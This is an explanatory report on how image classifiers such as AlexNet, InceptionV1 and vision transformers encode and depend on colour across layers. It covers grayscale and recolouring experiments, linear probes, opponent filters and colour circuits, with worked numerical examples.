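# How image classifiers represent colour, layer by layer

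## What is a layer-wise study of colour?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what it shows, usually from a fixed list of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Training on labelled photographs determines the network's numerical settings, called weights. Many of these networks train on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Colour enters the network as three numbers per pixel. A layer-wise study of colour measures the same colour-related property at one layer after another to find which layers carry it, an approach called layer-wise localisation.

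Vision scientists do this work to compare networks with eyes and brains. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much of primate colour vision appears in a network trained only to recognise objects. Machine-learning researchers have a more practical interest. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, point out that a network's decisions depend on the features it has learned, and that those features can reveal biases and shortcuts.

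### Colour as three numbers

A digital colour photograph is a stack of three grids, one each for red, green and blue (RGB), with values that usually run from 0 to 255. A photograph 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

RGB values suit screens and cameras but are awkward for describing colour, because making a surface lighter changes all three. Researchers therefore describe a colour by its hue (which colour it is), its chroma (how far it is from grey; many papers say saturation) and its luminance (how light it is). Hue and chroma fit on a disc with grey at the centre, where the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the chroma. Luminance is an axis at right angles to the disc. For example, the perception study *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* fixed the luminance, drew a circle around a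 neutral white and named each test colour by its angle.

Another way to describe the same space is with three opponent axes, which run from dark to light, from reddish to greenish and from bluish to yellowish. A crude version uses the RGB values directly, with R − G as the red–green axis and B − (R + G)/2 as the blue–yellow axis. Any grey has equal R, G and B, so it gives zero on both. An orange pixel with the values (200, 100, 50) gives +100 and −100, and a blue pixel with the values (50, 150, 186) gives −100 and +86. The two are almost opposite each other on the disc, about 176° apart, and at a similar distance from grey.

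Physiologists define the axes by the eye's three types of cone cell, called L, M and S for the long, middle and short wavelengths they are most sensitive to. In the widely used Derrington–Krauskopf–Lennie (DKL) space, one colour axis contrasts L with M, the other contrasts S with L and M together, and the light–dark axis adds L and M. *Neural differences between chromatic- and luminance-driven attentional salience in visual search* labels the ends of the colour axes reddish, greenish, bluish and yellowish. These names are approximate, and the review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* describes the axes as magenta to cyan and purple to greenish-yellow, rather than the pure red, green, blue and yellow of everyday experience. Flachot instead computed the axes from the training photographs, as the principal components of their pixel values (the uncorrelated directions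 along which the values vary most). A hue of 90° may therefore refer to different colours in different papers.

To take colour away, most software computes a single grey value per pixel:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights come from *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a standard of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. For the orange pixel, Y = 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7 = 124.2. For the blue pixel, Y = 14.95 + 88.05 + 21.2 = 124.2. Both pixels become the same grey, so they can't be told apart after the conversion.

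A network built for colour still needs three input channels, so software copies the grey value into all three, and both pixels become (124, 124, 124). According to *Grayscale*, from the documentation of the open-source vision library Kornia, the software applies the weights to the stored pixel values without first undoing the curve that relates those values to physical light. Y therefore only approximates luminance, and two pixels with equal Y can differ a little in how light they look.

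### Through a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. In the first layer, each filter has three slices, one per colour channel. At every position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products from all three slices. It then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form a new grid called a feature map. A filter and its map together are called a channel. This report also calls a channel a "unit", though some papers say kernel or neuron.

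Because the sum runs over the three colour slices, a filter can compare them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the smallest example, a filter one pixel wide with weight +1 on red and −1 on green. Before the nonlinear step, it produces +100 on the orange pixel above, −100 on the blue one and 0 on any grey. Its output changes sign where an orange area borders a blue one, even though the grayscale version of the picture has no edge there. A filter with the weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 would instead compute the grayscale image, discarding hue. Training determines which kinds of filter a network ends up with.

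Only the first layer works on RGB values. A second-layer filter has one slice for each first-layer feature map that feeds into it, and it can respond to colour only if some of those maps do. In a plain chain of layers, if no unit in one layer carries information about hue, later layers cannot recover it.

The region of the image that can affect a unit, its receptive field, grows with depth. One layer of 3 × 3 filters covers 3 × 3 pixels, and three such layers in a row cover 7 × 7. Pooling layers speed up this growth by keeping one number for each small neighbourhood of a map, often the largest, so that every later filter spans more of the image. In the networks Flachot examined, first-layer receptive fields are around 2% of the image's width, and those of the last layers are about as large as the whole image. These sizes are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep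 Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that pixels near the centre have far more influence than those at the rim, so the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the nominal one.

The stimuli needed to study colour depend on the layer. A first-layer unit can respond to little more than a patch or an edge, so simple coloured stimuli are enough to test it. A late unit may respond only when a particular colour appears with a particular shape, so a plain coloured disc may produce almost no response.

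At the end, a few "fully connected" layers combine all the remaining maps into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this design popular, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

### Through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language models to images. The vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224-pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and the network multiplies them by a table of learned weights to get a vector, which is also 768 numbers long in the model's "Base" version. The arithmetic is the same as in a convolution: each number in the vector is the output of one filter, 16 pixels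 wide with three colour slices, that moves from patch to patch without overlap. So here too, the weights of the first step determine which colour comparisons reach later layers.

The network adds a learned code for the patch's position, and the result is a token. One extra token, the class token, starts with no image content and collects what the classifier will need. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each of which makes two updates:

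z′ = Attention(Norm(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(Norm(z′)) + z′

Here z is the set of token vectors that enters the layer, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard range. Attention passes information between tokens. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every token is to it and adds their contents, weighted by relevance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-step network that processes each token on its own. After the last layer, a classifier turns the class token into category scores.

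Two features of this design matter for colour. The first is the residual connection, the "+ z" at the end of each update. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so colour information from the first step stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. Some convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, also have residual connections. The second feature is that, as Dorszewski and colleagues note, attention can cover the full image from the first layer, whereas the small receptive fields of a convolutional network limit it to local patterns at first. After a single layer, the token for a patch of sky may already contain some information about the colour of a bird in the opposite corner.

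"Colour at layer 3" is therefore ambiguous in a transformer unless the experimenter specifies which tokens and which point in the layer. For example, Dorszewski and colleagues record the 768 outputs of the MLP in each of their transformer's 12 layers. For comparison, they also record the last convolution in each of five stages of a ResNet.

### Responding to colour, decoding it and using it

A sentence such as "layer 5 encodes colour" can mean that colour changes the outputs of units in layer 5, that a researcher can work out the colour from those outputs, or that the network relies on that colour information to name the object. Each claim needs a different kind of experiment.

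Unit recording tests whether colour affects a unit's response by changing only the colour of a stimulus. Flachot borrowed one version from physiology and presented coloured discs on a grey background. For deeper units, Flachot searched the training photographs for the image patch that excited each unit most, then recoloured parts of the patch without changing its pattern of light and dark. Researchers turn such recordings into a score and call a unit colour-selective if its score is above a threshold, which they choose separately for each study.

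Researchers most often test whether colour is decodable by training a linear probe, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced for intermediate layers. They freeze the network, collect a layer's outputs h for many images and train a separate simple classifier to predict the colour from them. The probe computes Wh + b, which gives one score for each colour name, and picks the colour with the highest score. Training changes only W and b. Accuracy on new images, compared with chance, shows how readily the colour can be read out. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the colour from information that the network never used for that purpose, a risk that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the colour information may be missing or may be in a form that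 a linear probe cannot extract.

Representational similarity analysis is a related method that doesn't require training a classifier on colour names. The experimenter measures how far apart a layer's outputs are for every pair of stimuli (28 pairs for eight colours) and compares that table of distances with another, perhaps from human judgements or a different layer. If orange is closer to red than to green in both tables, the two systems arrange those colours alike. This method also describes what a layer contains without showing how the network uses it.

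To test the claim about use, the experimenter has to intervene. In ablation, the experimenter removes or neutralises part of the network and measures the change in the network's output. This can mean setting a unit's output to zero or to its average, or removing a direction v (a vector of length 1) from a layer's output h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Feeding the network grayscale photographs is also an intervention, but on the input, so it can show that colour matters somewhere in the network without showing where.

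A count of colour-selective units and a linear probe can give opposite impressions of the same layer, even when both are correct. For example, a unit that computes the absolute value of R − G gives 100 for the orange pixel, 100 for the blue pixel and 0 for grey. It responds to colour, but no probe could tell orange from blue by its output. Conversely, suppose one unit computes Y + 0.1(R − G) and another computes Y − 0.1(R − G). The orange pixel gives 134.2 and 114.2, and the blue pixel gives 114.2 and 134.2. Both units mostly follow lightness, so a strict threshold for colour selectivity might exclude them. But a linear probe that subtracts the second output from the first gets +20 for orange and −20 for blue, which separates the two perfectly.

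A slightly larger example shows that colour can be decodable from a layer even when the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose a network sorts pictures of bananas and balls, and half of each kind are in the orange above and half in the blue. Its last layer before the decision has two units. Unit c holds the average of R − G over the object, which is +100 or −100. Unit e holds the object's length divided by its width, which is 3 for bananas and 1 for balls. The network computes the score s = e − 2 and answers "banana" if s is positive. A probe on this layer can decode the colour correctly every time from the sign of c. If we set c to zero, every banana still scores +1 and every ball −1, so none of the classifier's answers change.

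Real networks can retain information they no longer use because nothing in their design forces them to discard it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access, and a transformer's residual connections make it easy to carry such information forward.

A classifier can also use colour to a greater or lesser degree. If the rule becomes s = e − 2 + 0.001c, orange bananas score 1.1, blue bananas 0.9, orange balls −0.9 and blue balls −1.1. Colour now shifts every score but changes no label. An ablation study that counts only wrong labels would show no effect of c, while one that compares the scores before and after ablation would show a small effect.

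## How much do image classifiers depend on colour?

The simplest way to test a classifier's dependence on colour is to convert its test photographs to grayscale and count the extra mistakes. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, did this with VGG-M, a 2014 network with five convolutional layers. On a subset of ImageNet, its top-1 error (the share of images whose highest-scoring category is wrong) rose from 27.50% to 51.12%. Its top-5 error (the share whose correct category is not among the five highest-scoring) rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and used it to argue against a belief among computer-vision researchers that colour is dispensable.

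### Grayscale tests on later networks

In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) removed colour from 49,101 ImageNet validation images and tested dozens of pretrained convolutional networks on them. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested a newly trained ResNet-34 on grayscale images. The table gives top-1 accuracy for some of these networks and the loss in percentage points.

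| Network | Colour (%) | No colour (%) | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 24.1 | De and Pedersen |
| VGG-M | 72.50 | 48.88 | 23.62 | Rafegas and colleagues |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 57.3 | 15.1 | De and Pedersen |
| ResNet-34 | 73.90 | 62.45 | 11.45 | Kihara and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 58.9 | 10.9 | De and Pedersen |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 10.3 | De and Pedersen |
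| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 | De and Pedersen |
| NFNet-F5 | 85.6 | 80.8 | 4.8 | De and Pedersen |

The VGG-M result is best read as evidence about older networks. Without colour, AlexNet lost more than 40% of its correct answers, while EfficientNet-B7 lost 6%. These networks differ in size, design and training, so the table alone can't show what caused the improvement. The EfficientNets are easier to compare because they share one design at increasing scale. From B0 to B7, the share of correct answers lost fell or stayed level at every step, which suggests that scale helps, although the larger versions also receive sharper images. The ResNet-34 result shows that recent training alone doesn't make an older design robust to the loss of colour.

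De and Pedersen removed colour by setting saturation to zero in the HSV colour space, which gives every pixel the value of its largest RGB channel. The orange and blue pixels from the first section, which both have Y = 124.2, would become 200 and 186. The method therefore also changes the pattern of light and dark, and some of the loss may come from that change.

The loss also depends on how fine the categories are, because a network that mixes up two species of bird still gives the right answer if the categories are broad. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used only 16 categories. Three networks lost an average of 4.81% accuracy on grayscale images, and human observers lost 1.88%, which was not statistically significant. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports an even smaller effect, a "very small" change across 76 pretrained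 networks. But it excluded 12 of the original 88 networks, including AlexNet, because they scored below 50% on low-contrast grayscale images. This selection left out networks that were likely to show a large loss.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

A network trained on colour photographs may fail on a grayscale one because the photograph lacks information the network needs. For example, a green snake is hard to tell from other snakes without colour. But the network may also fail when the photograph contains enough information, because its training set included few or no grayscale pictures. A first-layer filter that computes R − G outputs zero everywhere on a grayscale picture, so later layers, whose weights suit a mixture of colour and lightness signals, receive an unusual pattern of inputs.

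Training a second network on grayscale from the start separates the two effects. Write A(colour, grey) for the accuracy of a colour-trained network on grayscale images, and so on. Then:

A(colour, colour) − A(colour, grey) = [A(colour, colour) − A(grey, grey)] + [A(grey, grey) − A(colour, grey)]

The left side is the loss in the table above. The first bracket is the loss that remains when the network is trained on grayscale images and so can learn to make the most of shape, texture and lightness. The second bracket is the additional loss that occurs when the network has not been trained on grayscale images.

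Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained and tested CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on 128 × 128 pixel images with and without colour. Accuracy was 47.1% with colour. It fell by 5.8 points with a standard grayscale conversion, and by 5.2 points when the network learned how to reduce the three channels to one. AlexNet lost 24.1 points in De and Pedersen's test. If the two networks are comparable, about 6 of those points reflect lost information and about 18 reflect unfamiliar input. This split is rough because the studies used different image sizes and removed colour differently, but unfamiliarity appears to account for most of the loss.

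Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), who created VGG-M, made a similar comparison in *Return of the Devil in the Details*. They retrained the network on grayscale images and used its features to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller photograph collection. They scored it by mean average precision, which is highest when the classifier ranks every picture containing an object above every picture without it. The score fell from 79.89 to 77.00, or from 76.97 to 73.59 without extra cropped and mirrored copies of the images. These figures aren't directly comparable with the error rates of Rafegas and colleagues, because the task and measure differ. Still, a loss of about 3 points is much milder than the near-doubling of errors in a VGG-M trained on colour.

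For some tasks, a classifier trained without colour can be as accurate as one trained with it. In face recognition, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that a ResNet-18 trained on grayscale was significantly less accurate than one trained on colour, but that the difference disappeared with the deeper ResNet-101. The grayscale-trained ResNet-101 did equally well on colour photographs, which it had never seen in training. Colour probably helps little in identifying faces, so the result may not hold for fruit or birds.

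The accuracy lost by training a network on grayscale images shows how much colour adds to what a classifier can learn from other cues. Removing colour only at test time instead shows how strongly an existing classifier's answers depend on colour, even where it could have learned to do without it.

### When the colour is wrong

Changing a photograph's colours can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than removing them. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on recoloured versions of the patches that most excited each unit (see the first section). The networks were most accurate when a patch had the colours that its unit responded to most. They were more likely to misclassify a recoloured image if the original had strongly excited colour-selective units.

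In a summary of this work, Flachot reports that accuracy was lowest when the new hue was about 90° from the original, and lower than for the same images in grayscale. Accuracy was higher at 180°, possibly because some units responded to two hues in the same part of a patch, and these hues were usually close to opposite. Such a unit would still respond after a 180° shift in hue but not after a 90° shift.

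Kihara and colleagues tested the 2026 ResNet-34 after rotating the hue of whole images in steps of 36°. Mean accuracy was 61.8% over ten angles, including the unrotated original. Without the original, the average for the nine wrong hues is about 60.5%, which is 2 points below the grayscale result. That difference is not purely an effect of hue, because they rotated hue in HSV, which also changes lightness. For example, a rotation can turn pure yellow, with a Y of about 226, into pure blue, with a Y of only 29.

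A wrong colour can be worse than none, partly because it can count as evidence for a wrong category. When De and Pedersen set every hue to zero, which gives the whole image a reddish tinge, the networks tended to choose categories such as "meat market", "pomegranate" and "red wine". When they kept only the blue channel, the networks classified most images as underwater categories such as jellyfish, or as dimly lit night scenes. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 18.6%, and AlexNet's to 0.9%. Deleting two channels also removes much of the pattern of light and dark, so colour doesn't account for the whole drop.

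Real objects in unusual colours are also harder to classify, even for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions rather than with a fixed list of categories. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP on 37 classes from a fruit dataset. The researchers combined the class names with nine colours to make phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each phrase and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. CLIP's accuracy was 81.02% on the standard test set and 51.25% on the colour variants.

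The study probably goes too far in attributing the 30-point fall to colour alone. Web pictures of purple lemons may also differ from ordinary fruit photographs in variety, background or style, and some may be drawings. Recolouring the original photographs would better isolate the effect of colour. Even so, a fall this large suggests that learning from captions doesn't stop a model from relying on the usual colours of fruit.

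### Which classes suffer most?

Classifiers depend on colour much more for some categories than for others, which an average over 1,000 categories does not show. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) converted ImageNet's validation images to grayscale and measured how GoogLeNet's score changed for groups of related classes. The score fell by 67 points for prepared dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables. The network often mistook food for tableware, containers, fungi or fish. The score for wheeled vehicles fell by only 3 points, and the scores for seats and electronic equipment did not fall.

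Some manufactured objects also had large losses. Lifeboats lost 84 points, tennis balls 58, jack-o'-lanterns 48 and lipsticks 42, although several of these have distinctive shapes. In the training photographs, each of these objects had a characteristic colour, whereas vehicles and seats came in many colours. A network can learn to rely on colour when it reliably predicts the label, even if shape would have been enough.

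Because GoogLeNet had trained on colour, those losses include the cost of unfamiliar input. The class-by-class scores of Chatfield and colleagues largely avoid that problem, since their grayscale network had trained on grayscale:

- Potted plants fell from 60.3 to 48.9, the largest loss of the 20 classes.
- Cows fell from 80.1 to 72.4 and sheep from 80.5 to 73.7.
- Birds fell from 89.5 to 85.1.
- Cars barely changed, from 87.7 to 87.2, and sofas rose slightly, from 66.2 to 66.8.

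For plants and birds, the object's own colour is an obvious clue. The losses for cows and sheep are more surprising, because many other animals are also brown, black or white. Their surroundings may partly explain the losses, since a green field is evidence for a grazing animal, but the study didn't test this.

Dependence on colour also varies between fields. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, and found that networks for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour. A figure from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier of tissue samples, for example, would perform without colour.

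### Changing the training

If unfamiliarity causes much of the loss, adding grayscale images to the training should remove much of it. Kihara and colleagues found support for this using distillation, in which a "student" network learns from both the correct labels and the outputs of a "teacher" network. One ResNet-34 student learned the labels from colour images and was trained to match its teacher on grayscale ones. It scored 74.60% on colour and 69.51% on grayscale, a loss of 5.09 points. A control student, whose teacher had trained on ordinary colour images, scored 74.72% and 62.97%, a loss of 11.75 points. Training with grayscale images therefore raised the grayscale score by about 6.5 points and lowered the colour score by only about 0.1.

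Ordinary augmentation, which randomly distorts training images to make a network more robust, was less effective. The ResNet-34 in the table was trained with RandAugment, a standard set of distortions that includes colour changes, and still lost 11.45 points.

*Assessing the Importance of Colours for CNNs in Object Recognition* found that augmentation that forces a network to rely less on colour can lower its overall accuracy. Kihara and colleagues saw a similar drop in a student network whose teacher had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The student lost only 5.06 points on grayscale images, but its accuracy on colour images was 69.70%, 4.2 points below the ordinary network's. The teacher was also much weaker than an ordinary classifier, so reduced use of colour may not be the only cause.

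Training methods that don't target colour can also change how much a classifier depends on it. De and Pedersen found that AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of an image without changing colour or contrast, made a ResNet-50 more accurate on their colour-distorted images. Kihara and colleagues found the opposite effect with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Their adversarially trained ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 66.02% on colour images and 49.50% on grayscale. They suggest that such training suppresses fine texture and makes the network rely more on the remaining cues, including colour.

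## How do the first convolutional layers encode colour?

The first layer is the easiest part of a convolutional network to study, because its filters work directly on RGB values and researchers can display each filter's weights as a small colour image. Most of these filters respond either to differences in colour, largely regardless of lightness, or to differences in lightness, largely regardless of colour. The next few layers combine these filters' outputs into units that respond to colour edges, coloured spots or the absence of colour.

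### Opponent filters in numbers

A filter only two pixels wide has one set of weights for the left pixel and another for the right. Filter A computes R − G at both pixels and adds the results. On a uniform red patch with the values (200, 50, 50), it gives 150 + 150 = 300. On a uniform green patch (50, 200, 50), it gives −300. It is a single-opponent unit because red excites it and green inhibits it across its whole receptive field. If the left pixel is red and the right one green, the two halves cancel and the filter gives 0.

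Filter B computes R − G on the left but G − R on the right. The halves cancel on a uniform red patch and add up at the red–green edge, giving 150 + 150 = 300. B is a double-opponent unit because its colour preference reverses between the two halves.

Neither filter responds to an edge between light grey (200, 200, 200) and dark grey (50, 50, 50), since R − G is zero for any grey. Filter C does, because it adds R and G on the left and subtracts them on the right. It gives 400 − 100 = 300 at the grey edge and 0 at the red–green edge, where R + G is 250 on both sides.

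| Filter | Left pixel | Right pixel | Uniform red | Uniform green | Red–green edge | Light–dark grey edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, single-opponent | R − G | R − G | 300 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| B, double-opponent | R − G | G − R | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| C, lightness edge | R + G | −(R + G) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

These are the values before the nonlinear step. If that step replaces negative numbers with zero, A's output for green becomes 0, the same as for grey. To register both colours, the network needs a second filter with the opposite signs.

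Real filters need not separate colour from lightness. For example, a filter that subtracts R on the right from R on the left gives 150 at both the red–green edge and the grey edge, so its output mixes the two. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether their filters separate colour from lightness.

### Colour and lightness filters in AlexNet

AlexNet has 96 filters in its first layer. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), the first study in Flachot's thesis, examined them in 35 copies of the network, 34 newly trained and one pretrained, for a total of 3,360 filters. The copies differed slightly because training involves random steps.

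The study located each filter's preferred colour direction in the space described in the first section. The axes of that space are the principal components of the training pixels. One axis runs from dark to light, and the other two represent colour.

Two angles describe a filter's direction in this space. One is its preferred hue, and the other, its elevation, measures the balance between colour and lightness. A filter at 0° elevation responds only to colour, one at 90° only to lightness, and one at 45° equally to both. Filters A and B above would lie near 0°, and filter C near 90°.

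Flachot reports that the filters formed two major groups of about equal size, one mostly responsive to colour and the other mostly to lightness. The study set the boundary between the groups at 45°. That choice is a convention, but because the filters cluster, it matters less than it would if they were spread evenly over all angles.

The colour filters also tended to lie along the two colour axes, but this tendency was much weaker. Their preferred hues were broadly distributed, and the two axes became visible only when the study pooled all 35 networks. A single AlexNet therefore doesn't contain a neat set of filters for each axis.

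*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* compares this pattern to colour-responsive cells in the primate thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Those cells are also broadly tuned to two colour directions. The paper also points out that the two directions give a statistically efficient code, since they don't repeat each other's information. The match with the training pixels supports this idea, but it doesn't show that training produced such filters because they are efficient.

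### Two streams in AlexNet

AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics processors and split its early layers into two parallel streams, one per processor, which can't exchange information in the first two layers. Each stream has 48 first-layer filters of the same size. Nothing in the design assigns colour to either stream, but the developers noticed that one had learned mostly colour filters and the other mostly black-and-white ones.

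In the study of 35 networks, the separation was significantly greater than chance would produce in 32 of them, and nearly perfect in many. If, for example, 48 of the 96 filters were colour filters and were assigned to the streams at random, each stream would get about 24, and a split of 30 to 18 or more uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

The separation seems to make little difference to classification accuracy. Networks with a clearer separation were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all 35 networks, and the correlation accounts for about a sixth of that variance. It also doesn't show that separation improves accuracy, because a network whose training went well for other reasons might also have separated its filters more clearly.

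Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other designs into two streams, and when they trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. They suspect a feedback loop. If one stream happens to start with slightly more colour filters, its second-layer units will learn to use colour, and training will then favour more colour filters in that stream. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

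### Colour circuits in InceptionV1

The most detailed account of what happens after the first layer is of InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the previous section). Researchers, many of them at OpenAI, examined its units one by one and traced the weights between them. They call a group of connected units a circuit.

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast units and Gabor filters, which respond to light and dark stripes at a particular angle. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a colour-contrast unit as responding to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, much like filter B. The early layers contain many versions of this unit, with different hues and angles. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the unit by 180°. In filter B, for example, swapping red and green is the same as swapping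 left and right.

The network combines these edges to detect spots. In one circuit, several green–purple contrast units at different angles feed a centre-surround unit, which responds to green in the middle and purple around it. Such a spot has a green-to-purple edge on its right, a purple-to-green edge on its left, and corresponding edges above and below. The weights therefore rotate around the centre with the contrast unit's preferred angle. The centre-surround unit's response no longer depends on the angle of any one edge. Olah and colleagues found centre-surround units for various hues up to the seventh or eighth layer.

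Centre-surround units in one layer also feed those in the next. Among units that the researchers chose for their simple connections, the earlier unit with the same hue excited the later unit, those with slightly different hues inhibited it, and those with very different hues had almost no effect. Such connections would make the later unit more selective, because a yellowish green would partly suppress a unit for pure green. Other centre-surround units respond to a wider range of hues and have more complicated weights.

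Starting in mixed3a, the fourth of the five early layers that researchers have catalogued, many colour units compare colour with its absence, whereas earlier ones mostly compare a hue with its near-opposite. The new comparison requires a signal that colour is absent, which comes from a black-and-white detector whose large weights are almost all negative.

A simplified version with three colour inputs shows how negative weights can do this:

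output = max(0, 100 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the outputs of earlier units that respond to different colours. On a grey patch all three are zero, and the output is 100. On an orange patch, c₁ might be 150, and the output falls to 0. Any one of the colours is enough to switch the unit off, so it is active only when none of them is present. Without the constant 100, the output would always be zero, because the inputs are never negative.

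On a grayscale photograph, a unit like this would be active almost everywhere. That unusual activity may be one reason grayscale images disrupt a network trained on colour.

The network also has units that respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other. They draw on a general colour signal and a black-and-white signal. They feed later centre-surround units that respond to a colourless centre with colour around it, or the reverse.

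Colour contrast also helps the network find lines. Olah and colleagues describe a horizontal line detector. Horizontal colour edges excite it, and vertical ones inhibit it. The hue affects which contrast unit responds, but the line detector treats all hues alike, so an early colour unit can help the network find a shape without passing on the shape's colour.

### Colour units in one branch

From mixed3a on, each layer of InceptionV1 has four parallel branches, most with different filter sizes. The branch with 5 × 5 filters contains only 32 of mixed3a's 256 units, but Voss and colleagues found all 9 of the layer's "black and white versus colour" units there.

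If the 9 units were scattered at random over the layer, the first would have a 32 in 256 chance of landing in the branch, the second 31 in 255, and so on. The chance that all 9 would do so is:

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 0.0000000025

The probability of this grouping arising by chance is about 1 in 400 million. The researchers noticed the pattern while browsing the network, so they effectively had many opportunities to find something striking. But even with 200 possible pairings of a branch with a type of unit, the probability of such a result would be only about 1 in 2 million. The grouping is almost certainly real, provided that the researchers sorted the units into types correctly.

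The calculation rules out chance, but it does not identify the cause. The 5 × 5 branch is separate from the others, but it also has larger filters, which may simply be better for comparing a coloured area with a colourless one. Voss and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the next layer, mixed3b, which has similar features at the same scale. Its 5 × 5 branch contains all 30 curve-related units and doesn't specialise in colour. If filter size alone determined what a branch specialises in, the 5 × 5 branches of both layers should specialise in similar features.

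This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the two layers don't need exactly the same features. AlexNet is a cleaner comparison because its two streams have filters of the same size and still separate colour from lightness. Filter size can't explain the separation in AlexNet, though it may still influence which branch specialises in colour in InceptionV1.

To test whether branches create the separation or merely reveal it, Voss and colleagues looked at the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They made a table of the weights between the layers, ignored the signs and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a table down into its strongest patterns.

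Suppose two colour units each connect to two later units with a weight of 3 and to two others with a weight of 1, while two lightness units have these weights swapped. The average weight is 2, so every entry in the table of weights differs from the average by +1 or −1, depending only on whether the earlier unit responds to colour or lightness and which pair the later unit belongs to. Apart from the average, this colour–lightness division is the only pattern in the table, and the decomposition would find it.

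In the real network, the strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. Colour and black-and-white units therefore tend to connect to different units in the next layer, even when the network's design doesn't separate them. The second pattern appeared to separate fine detail from coarse detail. Both labels are the researchers' interpretation, based on looking at the units.

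If branches follow divisions that would exist without them, a network with more branches should also separate fine from coarse detail. Voss and colleagues trained a small network whose first layer had four branches. One learned fine black-and-white patterns, another medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, a third medium colour patterns, and the fourth coarse colour patterns. This result is better evidence than the decomposition alone, though it comes from one small model.

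All of these counts treat a unit as the natural thing to count, which may be misleading. Many units respond to several unrelated patterns, and the network may represent one pattern by a combination of units. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such combinations. It rewrites a layer's output x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the layer's activation space and each f is the strength of that feature in the image. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one image, so that each direction is more likely to stand for a single pattern.

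*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. Earlier attempts to classify one second-layer unit had failed. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, for colour contrast, and for edges regardless of their exact position. A count of colour units would therefore be partly wrong whether it included or excluded this unit.

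Gorton also found that features are often spread over several branches. In mixed3b, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on units in the 5 × 5 branch. The nine units in mixed3a do lie in one branch, but the features they help to represent may also involve units in other branches.

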